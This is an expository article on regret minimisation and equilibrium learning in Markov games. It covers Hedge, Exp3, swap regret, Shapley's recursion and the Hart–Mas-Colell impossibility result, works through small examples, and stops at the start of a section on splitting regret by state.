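# Regret minimisation by independent learners in Markov games

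## What is a Markov game, and what does each player know while learning?

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players acting in an environment that changes in response to what they do. The environment is always in one of several possible states. All players choose an action at the same time, and the state and their combined actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. It is now the usual framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn at the same time by trial and error. This kind of learning has produced programs that play Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy well.

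Regret minimisation is a way of learning to act without a model of the other players. A player compares its total reward with what some fixed alternative would have earned, and adjusts its behaviour so that the shortfall, called its regret, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Independent learners each do this using only their own experience, treating the other players as part of the environment. In games with a single state, if every player's regret grows this slowly, their average play approaches an equilibrium. With many states, whether this happens depends on details such as which alternatives count in the comparison and what each player observes.

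### The episodic game

The game has $m$ players and $S$ states, and the players play it for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Player $i$ has $A_i$ actions, and $A$ is the largest of the $A_i$. An episode starts in a state $s_1$. At step $h$, every player sees the current state $s_h$ and picks an action, which gives a joint action $\mathbf a_h=(a_{1,h},\dots,a_{m,h})$. Player $i$ receives the reward $r_{i,h}(s_h,\mathbf a_h)$, normally a number between 0 and 1, and the next state is drawn from the distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,\mathbf a_h)$. The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers cooperative games, competitive games and mixtures of the two.

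A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent making decisions in sequence. A Markov game with one state and one step is an ordinary matrix game, such as rock-paper-scissors.

A small example will do for the rest of the definitions. Two players play for $H=3$ steps, and there are two states, "open" and "shut". The game starts open. In the open state player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right, with these rewards for player 1 and these next states:

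| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, then shut | 0, then open |
| **Bottom** | 0, then open | 1, then open |

In the shut state, player 1 gets 0 whatever the players do, and the game reopens at the next step. Player 2's reward is always the negative of player 1's, so the game is zero-sum.

### Policies and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, so player $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $\pi_{i,h}(a\mid s)$. A history-dependent policy may also use everything the player has seen earlier in the episode, including its own past actions and rewards.

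With two states, two actions and ten steps, a player has $2^{20}$ deterministic Markov policies, about a million, but $2^{699{,}050}$ deterministic history-dependent ones, even if it ignores past rewards. In principle, any Markov game can be treated as a huge matrix game in which each "action" is a whole policy, so every learning algorithm for matrix games applies. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, point out that this approach is intractable.

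A joint policy $\pi$ specifies how all the players behave. It is a product policy if they randomise independently, and a correlated policy if their random choices may depend on a common signal. In a Markov game, "the average play of a learning run" means the policy in which the players draw an episode number $k$ uniformly from 1 to $K$, all see the result, and then each follow the policy they used in episode $k$. This is a correlated policy, even if the joint policy $\pi^k$ used in each episode was a product policy.

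The value of a joint policy to player $i$, from state $s$ at step $h$, is the expected reward still to come:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{i,h'}(s_{h'},\mathbf a_{h'})\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big].$$

The expected total reward for a whole episode is $V_i^\pi$, short for $V_{i,1}^\pi(s_1)$. The quantity $Q_{i,h}^\pi(s,a_i)$ is the expected reward to come if player $i$ takes action $a_i$ now and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards.

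### The decision problem one player faces

Hold the other players' policies fixed, and suppose that they are Markov. Player $i$ then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, the induced decision process. Writing $\pi_{-i}^k$ for the others' policies in episode $k$, its rewards and transitions are averages over what the others do:

$$\tilde r^{\,k}_{i,h}(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi^k_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_{i,h}(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \tilde P^{\,k}_{i,h}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi^k_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P_h(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

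Player $i$ never needs to know that other players exist. Mao and Başar (2021) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* that the environment is stationary from player $i$'s point of view and that some Markov policy is a best response.

The difficulty is the dependence on $k$. In the example, suppose player 2 plays Left with probability $q$. For player 1, Top then gives an average reward of $q$ and leads to the shut state with probability $q$, while Bottom gives an average reward of $1-q$ and keeps the game open. If player 2 learns to move from $q=0.9$ to $q=0.1$, the average reward from Top falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and so does the chance that Top leads to the shut state. Player 1 isn't told of either change. In a matrix game, only the rewards can change in this way.

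### What the players see

Researchers study several information models, and a guarantee proved in one often fails in another. Of the models in common use, full feedback gives players the most information. After each episode, player $i$ learns the exact value $Q_{i,h}^{\pi^k}(s,a_i)$ of every one of its actions at every state and step, including states that the episode never reached. No real system offers this, but theorists use it to study the problem of opponents changing their policies without the added problem of estimation. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses it this way.

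Under bandit feedback (which Yorulmaz and colleagues call "partial feedback"), the player sees only its own trajectory, meaning the states it passed through, the actions it took and the rewards it got. It has to estimate everything else, which sometimes requires trying actions that look bad.

Then there is the question of whether players can watch one another's actions. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, assume that they can when writing down definitions, but the learning algorithm they propose does not use the information. In some games it is decisive. Renault (2015), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, works through the Big Match, where player 1 decides in each round whether to stop the game. Stopping while player 2 plays Left pays player 1 a reward of 1 for ever after, and stopping against Right pays 0 for ever. Continuing pays 0 against Left and 1 against Right. Blackwell and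 Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1 can secure an average of nearly one half in every sufficiently long game, by stopping with a probability that depends on how often player 2 has gone each way. No Markov strategy secures anything above zero. And if player 1 cannot observe player 2's actions at all, the guarantee of one half is gone. (Under bandit feedback player 1 could work the actions out here, since continuing pays differently against Left and Right. Own rewards are not always so informative.)

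The last item is shared randomness, meaning random bits that all players see. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) assumes that players who follow a correlated policy have a common source of randomness, such as a shared random seed. A seed agreed in advance lets players coordinate without sending messages.

In fully decentralised learning, each player uses only the states, its own actions and its own rewards, and players do not communicate. Authors differ on what else to rule out. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) assumes that players cannot see opponents' individual actions, rewards or policies, but can learn from aggregate feedback. Yorulmaz and colleagues use the term "radically uncoupled" for a stricter version that also forbids shared random bits. Even then, all players can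 run the same algorithm (self-play), as long as each copy uses only its own player's data.

### Regret

Suppose the players use the product policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ over $K$ episodes. The external regret of player $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)=\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}^k}-V_i^{\pi^k}\Big),$$

where $\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}^k$ means that player $i$ follows $\pi_i'$ while the others do what they actually did in episode $k$. So the benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if $\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)/K$ goes to zero, and a bound such as $\sqrt K$ is enough for that. (Some results use a weaker benchmark, Nash-value regret, which replaces the best policy in hindsight with the minimax value of the game.)

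The maximum has to run over some class of policies, and the choice of class matters. A Markov best response exists against any fixed Markov opponent, but Foster and colleagues stress that Markov policies no longer suffice once the opponent changes policy between episodes.

For example, suppose player 2 in the open-and-shut game plays Left throughout every odd episode and Right throughout every even one. Player 1's best Markov policy averages 3/2 per episode. A history-dependent policy can earn 2 in every episode by playing Top at step 1 and choosing its later actions based on the reward. If the reward is 1, it waits through the shut state and plays Top again. If the reward is 0, it plays Bottom twice. The first reward reveals which kind of episode this is, but a Markov policy cannot use that information at step 3, when the game is open in both cases. A player who earns 3/2 per episode therefore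 has zero regret against Markov policies and a regret of $K/2$ against history-dependent ones. Regret here means regret against history-dependent policies unless a smaller class is specified.

Swap regret allows a finer kind of second thought. A strategy modification $\phi$ is a rule that takes the history so far, the current state and the action the player was about to take, and returns an action to take in its place. Writing $\phi\diamond\pi_i$ for the policy $\pi_i$ altered in this way,

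$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_i(K)=\max_{\phi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_i^{(\phi\diamond\pi_i^k)\times\pi_{-i}^k}-V_i^{\pi^k}\Big).$$

The rule $\phi$ may ignore the intended action and simply follow some other policy, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

### Equilibria

An equilibrium is a joint policy that no player can profitably leave alone. A product policy $\pi$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

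$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\le\epsilon .$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) satisfies the same inequality, but $\pi$ may be correlated. The deviating player commits to $\pi_i'$ beforehand and gives up access to the common signal. For a correlated equilibrium (CE) the player keeps the signal, sees the action recommended to it, and still cannot gain more than $\epsilon$ from any strategy modification:

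$$\max_{\phi}V_i^{(\phi\diamond\pi_i)\odot\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\odot$ marks that the players' random choices may still be linked.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE, but neither converse holds. Traffic lights are the usual example of a CE that is not a Nash equilibrium. Each driver does best to obey the light if the other does, but the drivers' actions are not independent, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

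Rock-paper-scissors gives an example of a CCE that is not a CE. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a device picks uniformly among the six pairs of moves that do not tie. Each player averages 0. Committing in advance to any one move also averages 0, because the opponent's move is uniform, so this is a CCE. But a player told "Rock" knows that the opponent will play Paper or Scissors, and switching to Scissors raises its expected payoff from 0 to 1/2, so this is not a CE. If two players cycle through those six pairs over six episodes, each ends with an external regret of 0 and a swap regret of 3.

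In general, if every player's external regret is at most $\epsilon K$, the uniform mixture of the $K$ policies is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, and the converse also holds. Vanishing swap regret similarly leads to a CE. Most of the literature aims at CE and CCE because computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for two-player matrix games with general rewards, so researchers don't expect a polynomial-time algorithm.

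An episodic Markov game always has a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies, and Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, constructs one by backward induction. The procedure sets all values after the last step to zero. Each state at the last step is then a matrix game, and the procedure finds a Nash equilibrium of it and records each player's payoff as that player's value for the state. At the step before, it adds the expected value of the next state to each matrix entry and solves the resulting games, and it repeats this back to step 1. Each matrix game may be hard to solve, and the procedure needs a full description of the game in advance, which independent learners do not have.

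### Shapley's recursion

In a two-player zero-sum game the matrix games become easy. Each has a single value, $\mathrm{val}(M)=\max_x\min_y x^{\top}My$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' mixed strategies: the amount player 1 can guarantee, and also the most player 2 need concede. Backward induction then reduces to a recursion for player 1's value, with $V_{H+1}=0$:

$$V_h(s)=\operatorname*{val}_{a_1,a_2}\Big[r_h(s,a_1,a_2)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

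For the open-and-shut game it takes a few lines. At step 3 there is no future, so the open state is the bare matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, with value 1/2 when both players toss a fair coin. The shut state is worth 0. At step 2, Top against Left earns 1 and leads to the shut state, now worth 0. The other three outcomes lead to the open state, worth 1/2. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+0&0+\tfrac12\\[2pt]0+\tfrac12&1+\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

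Player 1 should play Top with probability 2/3, which yields $\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac56$ against Left and $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac32=\tfrac56$ against Right. So $V_2(\text{open})=5/6$, and $V_2(\text{shut})=1/2$, since the game reopens with one step to go. A player who ignored the future and tossed a fair coin at step 2 would guarantee only 3/4.

At step 1 the matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}3/2&5/6\\5/6&11/6\end{pmatrix}$, and the value of the three-step game is $V_1(\text{open})=37/30$, about 1.23. Player 1's optimal probability of playing Top in the open state is 3/5 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 1/2 at step 3, which is why policies in the episodic game depend on the step.

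Shapley's version had no last step. Play stops after each step with some positive probability, whatever the players do. If that probability is always $1-\gamma$, the expected total reward is the discounted sum $\sum_{h\ge1}\gamma^{h-1}r_{i,h}$, and this infinite-horizon discounted game is the other standard form of the model. The value now appears on both sides of the recursion, with $\gamma$ in front of the future term. Each application of the recursion multiplies the distance between any two guesses at the values by at most $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution, and repeated application converges to it. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) goes through the proof. With $\gamma=1/2$, the open state of the example is worth $5-\sqrt{17}\approx0.877$, and player 1 always plays Top there with probability about 0.56. Stationary policies, which ignore the step number, are optimal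 in such games. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi extended the existence of stationary equilibria to any finite number of players with arbitrary rewards. Many finite-horizon results carry over to the discounted game by truncation, because with rewards between 0 and 1 everything after step $L$ is worth at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than 0.0003 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=100$.

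## Why does low regret lead to equilibrium when there is only one state?

With one state and one step per episode, a Markov game is a matrix game that the same players repeat $K$ times, and the main results have short proofs.

In round $k$ player $i$ chooses a mixed strategy $x_i^k$, which gives a probability to each of its actions. Against the others' strategies in that round, action $a$ earns on average

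$$g_i^k(a)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim x_{-i}^k}\big[r_i(a,a_{-i})\big],$$

a number between 0 and 1, and the player's own expected reward is $\langle x_i^k,g_i^k\rangle=\sum_a x_i^k(a)\,g_i^k(a)$. A fixed mixed strategy never earns more than the best of the actions it mixes, so the best policy in hindsight is a single action, and external regret becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)=\max_a\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(g_i^k(a)-\langle x_i^k,g_i^k\rangle\Big).$$

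### Hedge

James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can drive its average regret to zero whatever the opponent does, though his method required the player to know the whole reward matrix. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, derive the same guarantee from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with vector-valued payoffs. The player tracks its running regret for each action and plays actions with probability proportional to their regret, ignoring those whose regret is negative. After $K$ rounds the player's total regret is at most $\sqrt{KA}$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

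The Hedge algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights, depends far less on $A$. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduced it with the story of a gambler who divides each race's stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing. (It generalises an earlier rule by Littlestone and Warmuth.) The player starts with equal probabilities and after each round multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the action's reward:

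$$x^{k+1}(a)=\frac{x^k(a)\,e^{\eta g^k(a)}}{\sum_b x^k(b)\,e^{\eta g^k(b)}} .$$

The number $\eta>0$ is the step size, which sets how fast the player reacts.

The proof of the regret bound, which follows Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, tracks one quantity from two sides. Let $G^k(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned in the first $k$ rounds, and let $W_k=\sum_a e^{\eta G^k(a)}$, so that $W_0=A$. A sum of positive terms is at least its largest term, which gives

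$$\ln\frac{W_K}{W_0}\ \ge\ \eta\max_a G^K(a)-\ln A .$$

Since $x^k(a)=e^{\eta G^{k-1}(a)}/W_{k-1}$, each single round satisfies

$$\ln\frac{W_k}{W_{k-1}}=\ln\sum_a x^k(a)\,e^{\eta g^k(a)}\ \le\ \eta\langle x^k,g^k\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which applies to any random variable that stays within an interval of length 1. Adding up the $K$ rounds and comparing with the lower bound gives

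$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta K}{8}=\sqrt{\tfrac K2\ln A}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{8\ln A/K}.$$

The proof does not depend on how the vectors $g^k$ are generated. The other players may be learning, playing at random or trying to harm the player as much as possible, and they may even know $x^k$ before they choose. The player needs to know its own rewards but not anyone else's.

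For example, in matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, and player 2 gets the reverse. With $A=2$ actions and $K=10{,}000$ rounds, the step size is about 0.0235 and the regret bound is $\sqrt{5000\ln 2}\approx 59$, or 0.006 per round. If player 1 uses Hedge and player 2 always shows Heads, player 1 plays Heads with probability 91% after 100 rounds and ends with a regret of about 30.

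Now suppose that player 2 flips a fair coin every round and player 1's regret is computed from the actual flips. Every algorithm earns 5,000 on average, but the side that comes up more often will typically have come up about 5,040 times. The average regret is therefore about 40 for every algorithm, so none can guarantee less than that, and Hedge's guarantee of 59 is not far above it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no algorithm can improve the constant in Hedge's bound when $K$ and $A$ are both large.

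A player who does not know $K$ in advance cannot set $\eta$ this way. It can restart Hedge in blocks of growing length, but this raises the regret bound in the example from 59 to about 201. Shrinking $\eta$ over time gives a better bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi get 118, and *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of $\sqrt{K\ln A}$, or 83 in the example, using $\eta_k=\sqrt{4\ln A/k}$.

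With 1,000 actions in place of two, Hedge's bound rises only to 186. Blackwell's rule would guarantee about 3,160.

### Exp3: learning from one reward at a time

Hedge uses the whole vector $g^k$, including the rewards of actions that the player didn't take. Under bandit feedback the player draws an action $a^k$ from $x^k$ and sees only its reward, $\rho^k$. The Exp3 algorithm fills in the missing entries with an estimate,

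$$\hat g^k(a)=1-\frac{\mathbb 1\{a=a^k\}\,(1-\rho^k)}{x^k(a)},$$

and runs Hedge on $\hat g^k$. An untried action gets the optimistic value 1. The action that the player did take absorbs a correction, and dividing by $x^k(a)$ makes this larger for actions that the player seldom tries. The average of $\hat g^k(a)$ over the random draws is exactly $g^k(a)$.

The estimates can be very negative, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. Using $e^{-z}\le 1-z+z^2/2$ for $z\ge0$ in its place, the term $\eta^2/8$ becomes at most $\eta^2A/2$ on average, and the rest of the proof goes through. The expected regret is then at most

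$$\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta AK}{2}=\sqrt{2KA\ln A}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{2\ln A/(KA)},$$

the same figure as in *Adaptive Online Learning for Gradient-Based Optimizers* (2019). For matching pennies this is 167 where Hedge has 59. With 1,000 actions it comes to 11,750, more than the 10,000 rounds of the game, so the bound is empty: a player who sees one reward at a time has barely sampled each action ten times. The bound also concerns an average over runs, and a single run can go a good deal worse. Refinements of Exp3 give a bound of nearly the same order with high probability, which is what the equilibrium results below call for.

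### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose every player has an average external regret of at most $\epsilon$. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of play,

$$\bar\mu=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K x_1^k\times\dots\times x_m^k .$$

The gain to player $i$ from committing in advance to action $a'$ is

$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\bar\mu}\big[r_i(a',a_{-i})-r_i(\mathbf a)\big]=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(g_i^k(a')-\langle x_i^k,g_i^k\rangle\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)}{K}\le\epsilon .$$

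So $\bar\mu$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, because the benchmark in the definition of regret is the same as the deviation in the definition of CCE. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) states this as an exact identity: the largest average regret of any player equals the distance of $\bar\mu$ from being a CCE. The players may use different algorithms, and none of them has to know that the result is an equilibrium.

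The average has to be over joint play, because averaging each player's strategy separately can lose the equilibrium. Take two drivers who meet at a crossing every day. Stopping pays 3/4, going pays 1 if the other driver stops, and going pays 0 if both go. If they take turns, each goes half the time and averages 7/8. This beats both always stopping (3/4) and always going (1/2), so their average joint play is a CCE. If each driver instead tosses a separate coin to decide whether to go, each averages only 5/8, and either would do better by always stopping.

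In a two-player zero-sum game it is safe to average separately, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Let $M$ be player 1's reward matrix, let player 2's rewards be $-M$, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two players' average strategies. Write $c$ for player 1's average reward over the run. If both average regrets are at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_x x^\top M\bar y-c\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad c-\min_y\bar x^\top My\le\epsilon .$$

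Adding the two inequalities cancels $c$:

$$\max_x x^\top M\bar y-\min_y\bar x^\top My\le2\epsilon .$$

The reward $\bar x^\top M\bar y$ lies between these two extremes, so neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating, and $(\bar x,\bar y)$ is a $2\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. With general rewards, each player has its own $c$, and these terms do not cancel. The players need not have the same feedback. *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) applies this argument to a game in which one player sees full reward vectors and the other sees only bandit feedback.

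If both players of matching pennies run Hedge for 10,000 rounds, $2\epsilon$ is about 0.012. In this game the gap on the left of the last inequality equals the distance from one half of player 1's average probability of Heads, plus the same distance for player 2. Both averages therefore lie between 0.488 and 0.512. The strategies at any one moment can be much further off, and may keep circling the equilibrium. If the players sample their actions, player 1's average reward can also fall below its expected value by chance, but with 99% probability by no more than 0.015.

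The same inequality proves von Neumann's minimax theorem, that in a zero-sum game it makes no difference which player has to reveal its mixed strategy first. Revealing first can only hurt, and the inequality shows that it hurts by at most $2\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon>0$. Freund and Schapire (1996) gave this proof in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, where one player uses Hedge and the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. They also point out that, unlike a player who computes a minimax strategy beforehand, a Hedge player can start without knowing the matrix. It earns nearly the value of the game against a perfect opponent and can earn more against a weak one.

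### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

For many applications CCE and external regret are too weak, as *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) notes, and swap regret gives the stronger guarantee. In a matrix game a strategy modification is just a map $\phi$ from actions to actions, and the gain from following $\phi$ under $\bar\mu$ is

$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\bar\mu}\big[r_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})-r_i(\mathbf a)\big]=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_a x_i^k(a)\Big(g_i^k(\phi(a))-g_i^k(a)\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{SwapReg}_i(K)}{K}.$$

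If every player's average swap regret is at most $\epsilon$, then $\bar\mu$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate CE.

Hedge by itself controls only external regret, but Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to build a low-swap-regret algorithm out of copies of it. The player runs $A$ copies of Hedge, one for each action. In round $k$ copy $a$ produces a distribution $q_a^k$, and the player looks for a mixed strategy that the copies jointly reproduce:

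$$x^k(b)=\sum_a x^k(a)\,q_a^k(b)\quad\text{for every action }b.$$

Such a strategy always exists, because it is the long-run distribution of a random walk that jumps from $a$ to $b$ with probability $q_a^k(b)$. After the round, copy $a$ receives the reward vector $x^k(a)\,g^k$, its share of the outcome. Copy $a$ has low regret against always playing $\phi(a)$, so

$$\sum_k x^k(a)\,g^k(\phi(a))\le\sum_k x^k(a)\,\langle q_a^k,g^k\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac K2\ln A}.$$

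Because of how $x^k$ was chosen, summing over $a$ turns the first term on the right into the player's own reward. The swap regret is therefore at most $A\sqrt{(K/2)\ln A}$, which is 118 for matching pennies. More careful tuning reduces this bound to order $\sqrt{KA\ln A}$.

For a large action set that is still a lot of rounds, on the order of $A\ln A/\epsilon^2$ for an average swap regret of $\epsilon$. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs $(\ln A/\epsilon)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds. This number depends on $A$ only through its logarithm but grows very quickly as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the algorithm is useful when the action set is huge and modest accuracy is enough.

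Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe players with bandit feedback, who see only their own rewards and may not know how many others are in the game. If all the players use a suitable bandit algorithm, the frequencies of their joint actions still converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

### Faster learning when everyone uses the same algorithm

Hedge's $\sqrt K$ regret is the best possible rate against an arbitrary opponent, but opponents who run a similar algorithm with small steps change their strategies slowly. Optimistic Hedge exploits this by using the latest reward vector as a forecast of the next one, so it replaces $g^k$ in the update with $2g^k-g^{k-1}$.

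Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, proved that the average regret of plain Hedge in self-play is at best of order $1/\sqrt K$, while optimistic Hedge with two players achieves $K^{-5/6}$, so its total regret grows like $K^{1/6}$. Daskalakis and colleagues reduced this growth to $(\ln K)^4$ in 2021, for any number of players, and Ha has now proved a bound of order $\sqrt m\,\ln A\,\ln K$ for the same simple update with a constant step size. Ha also lists two algorithms from 2026 whose regret doesn't grow with $K$. Their regret bounds depend more heavily on the number of players (a factor of $m^3$ in one and $m^{21}$ in the other), and they are harder to run because each round involves an inner computation as well as a closed-form update.

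All these fast rates are proved for the case where every player uses the prescribed algorithm and sees its exact expected reward vector. Hedge's bound of $\sqrt{(K/2)\ln A}$ holds whatever the other players do.

### Nash equilibrium in general games

The Nash result above relies on the zero-sum structure. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in all games. A rule is uncoupled if the way a player changes its strategy doesn't depend on the other players' reward functions. It may depend on the player's own reward function and on everyone's current strategies, which is more than an independent learner sees. All the algorithms above are uncoupled.

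The theorem covers rules that one can write as differential equations in continuous time,

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;\,r_i)\qquad\text{for every player }i,$$

where $F_i$ is deterministic, continuously differentiable and does not change with time. The games in question each have a single Nash equilibrium, so there is no problem of choosing among several. The rule has to reach the equilibrium from every starting point, in every game of the family, and the equilibrium must be stable in the usual linear sense: every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at that point has a negative real part. Hart and Mas-Colell exhibit particular games such that no uncoupled rule meets these requirements on any family that contains all the games close to one of them.

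One of their examples is a three-player game due to James Jordan. Each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Let $x_1,x_2,x_3$ be the players' probabilities of their first action. The only Nash equilibrium is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If player 3's rewards change slightly, so that one of its two ways to differ from player 1 is worth a little more than the other, player 1's equilibrium probability has to move to keep player 3 indifferent. The equilibrium becomes $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where $y$ can be any value near one half, depending on the change. A rule that converges must be at rest there, so $F_1(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=0$. But the rule is uncoupled and player 1's own rewards have not changed, so $F_1$ has not changed either. So in the original game $F_1(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=0$ for every $y$ near one half,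 and the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero at the equilibrium.

The same is true for players 2 and 3, so the derivative matrix has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

The argument doesn't assume that players are sensible, or even that they try to raise their rewards. It also doesn't involve computing time, so it is separate from the PPAD-hardness of finding Nash equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, however, a player's own rewards determine the other's, so requiring a learning rule to be uncoupled excludes nothing. Hart and Mas-Colell list these games and two-player potential games among the families where uncoupled rules do reach Nash equilibrium. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibrium in all games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which coordination must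 enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

Despite the theorem, uncoupled players can reach equilibrium by random search. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies players who can randomise their actions in discrete rounds and who see everyone's actions. If behaviour may depend only on the last round, no uncoupled rule reaches a pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one. If it may depend on the last two rounds, a simple rule does. A player repeats its action if no player changed action between the two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. Eventually the players happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, and after that nobody changes action.

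For mixed equilibria, a longer but still finite recall makes the frequencies of play converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players' round-by-round probabilities can also converge, but this requires a finite memory that the players can freeze, because remembering only the last $R$ rounds is not enough.

This is a slow exhaustive search. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, a random round hits the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024, so two hits in a row take about a million rounds. With twenty players, they take about a trillion. Hedge's regret bound doesn't depend on the number of players.

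Hart and Mas-Colell also note that requiring players to be even mildly sensible can stop them from reaching a Nash equilibrium. In Jordan's game, players who refuse to play whichever action is currently worst never settle at the Nash equilibrium. And if players see only their own rewards, as independent learners do, they probably have to keep experimenting even when they seem to have reached an equilibrium, so at best they will be near one most of the time.

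## What goes wrong when the game has many states?

A Markov game can be treated as a huge matrix game whose actions are whole policies, so a player can run Hedge over policies. The player picks a policy before each episode and follows it to the end, and each episode counts as one round.

Take a game with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions. A deterministic Markov policy chooses one of two actions for each of the 100 combinations of state and step, which makes $2^{100}$ policies, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. An episode pays between 0 and $H$, so Hedge's bound from the one-state case grows by a factor of $H$, and the number of policies, $A^{SH}$, takes the place of the number of actions:

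$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)\le H\sqrt{\tfrac K2\ln A^{SH}}=H\sqrt{\tfrac K2\,SH\ln A}.$$

For 10,000 episodes the bound is about 5,900, or 0.59 per episode, where an episode can pay up to 10. After a million episodes it is 0.06 per episode. (This is regret against Markov policies. Covering history-dependent ones takes a much longer list.)

The method is sound, but it takes too much computation to run because Hedge stores one weight per policy. A machine that updated $10^{18}$ weights a second would need 40,000 years to process a single episode. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, reject the approach as computationally infeasible. They also want a regret bound that, unlike this one, does not grow with the number of states.

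Players can instead put a small learner in every state. In the episodic game this means one copy of Hedge for each state and step, so 100 copies with two weights each. The copies' mixed strategies together form a Markov policy. After episode $k$, the copy at state $s$ and step $h$ receives the reward vector $Q_{i,h}^{\pi^k}(s,\cdot)$, the expected reward to come for each action, which the player knows under full feedback. Each copy then has low regret, and the player's overall regret depends on how these local regrets add up.

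### Splitting regret by state and step

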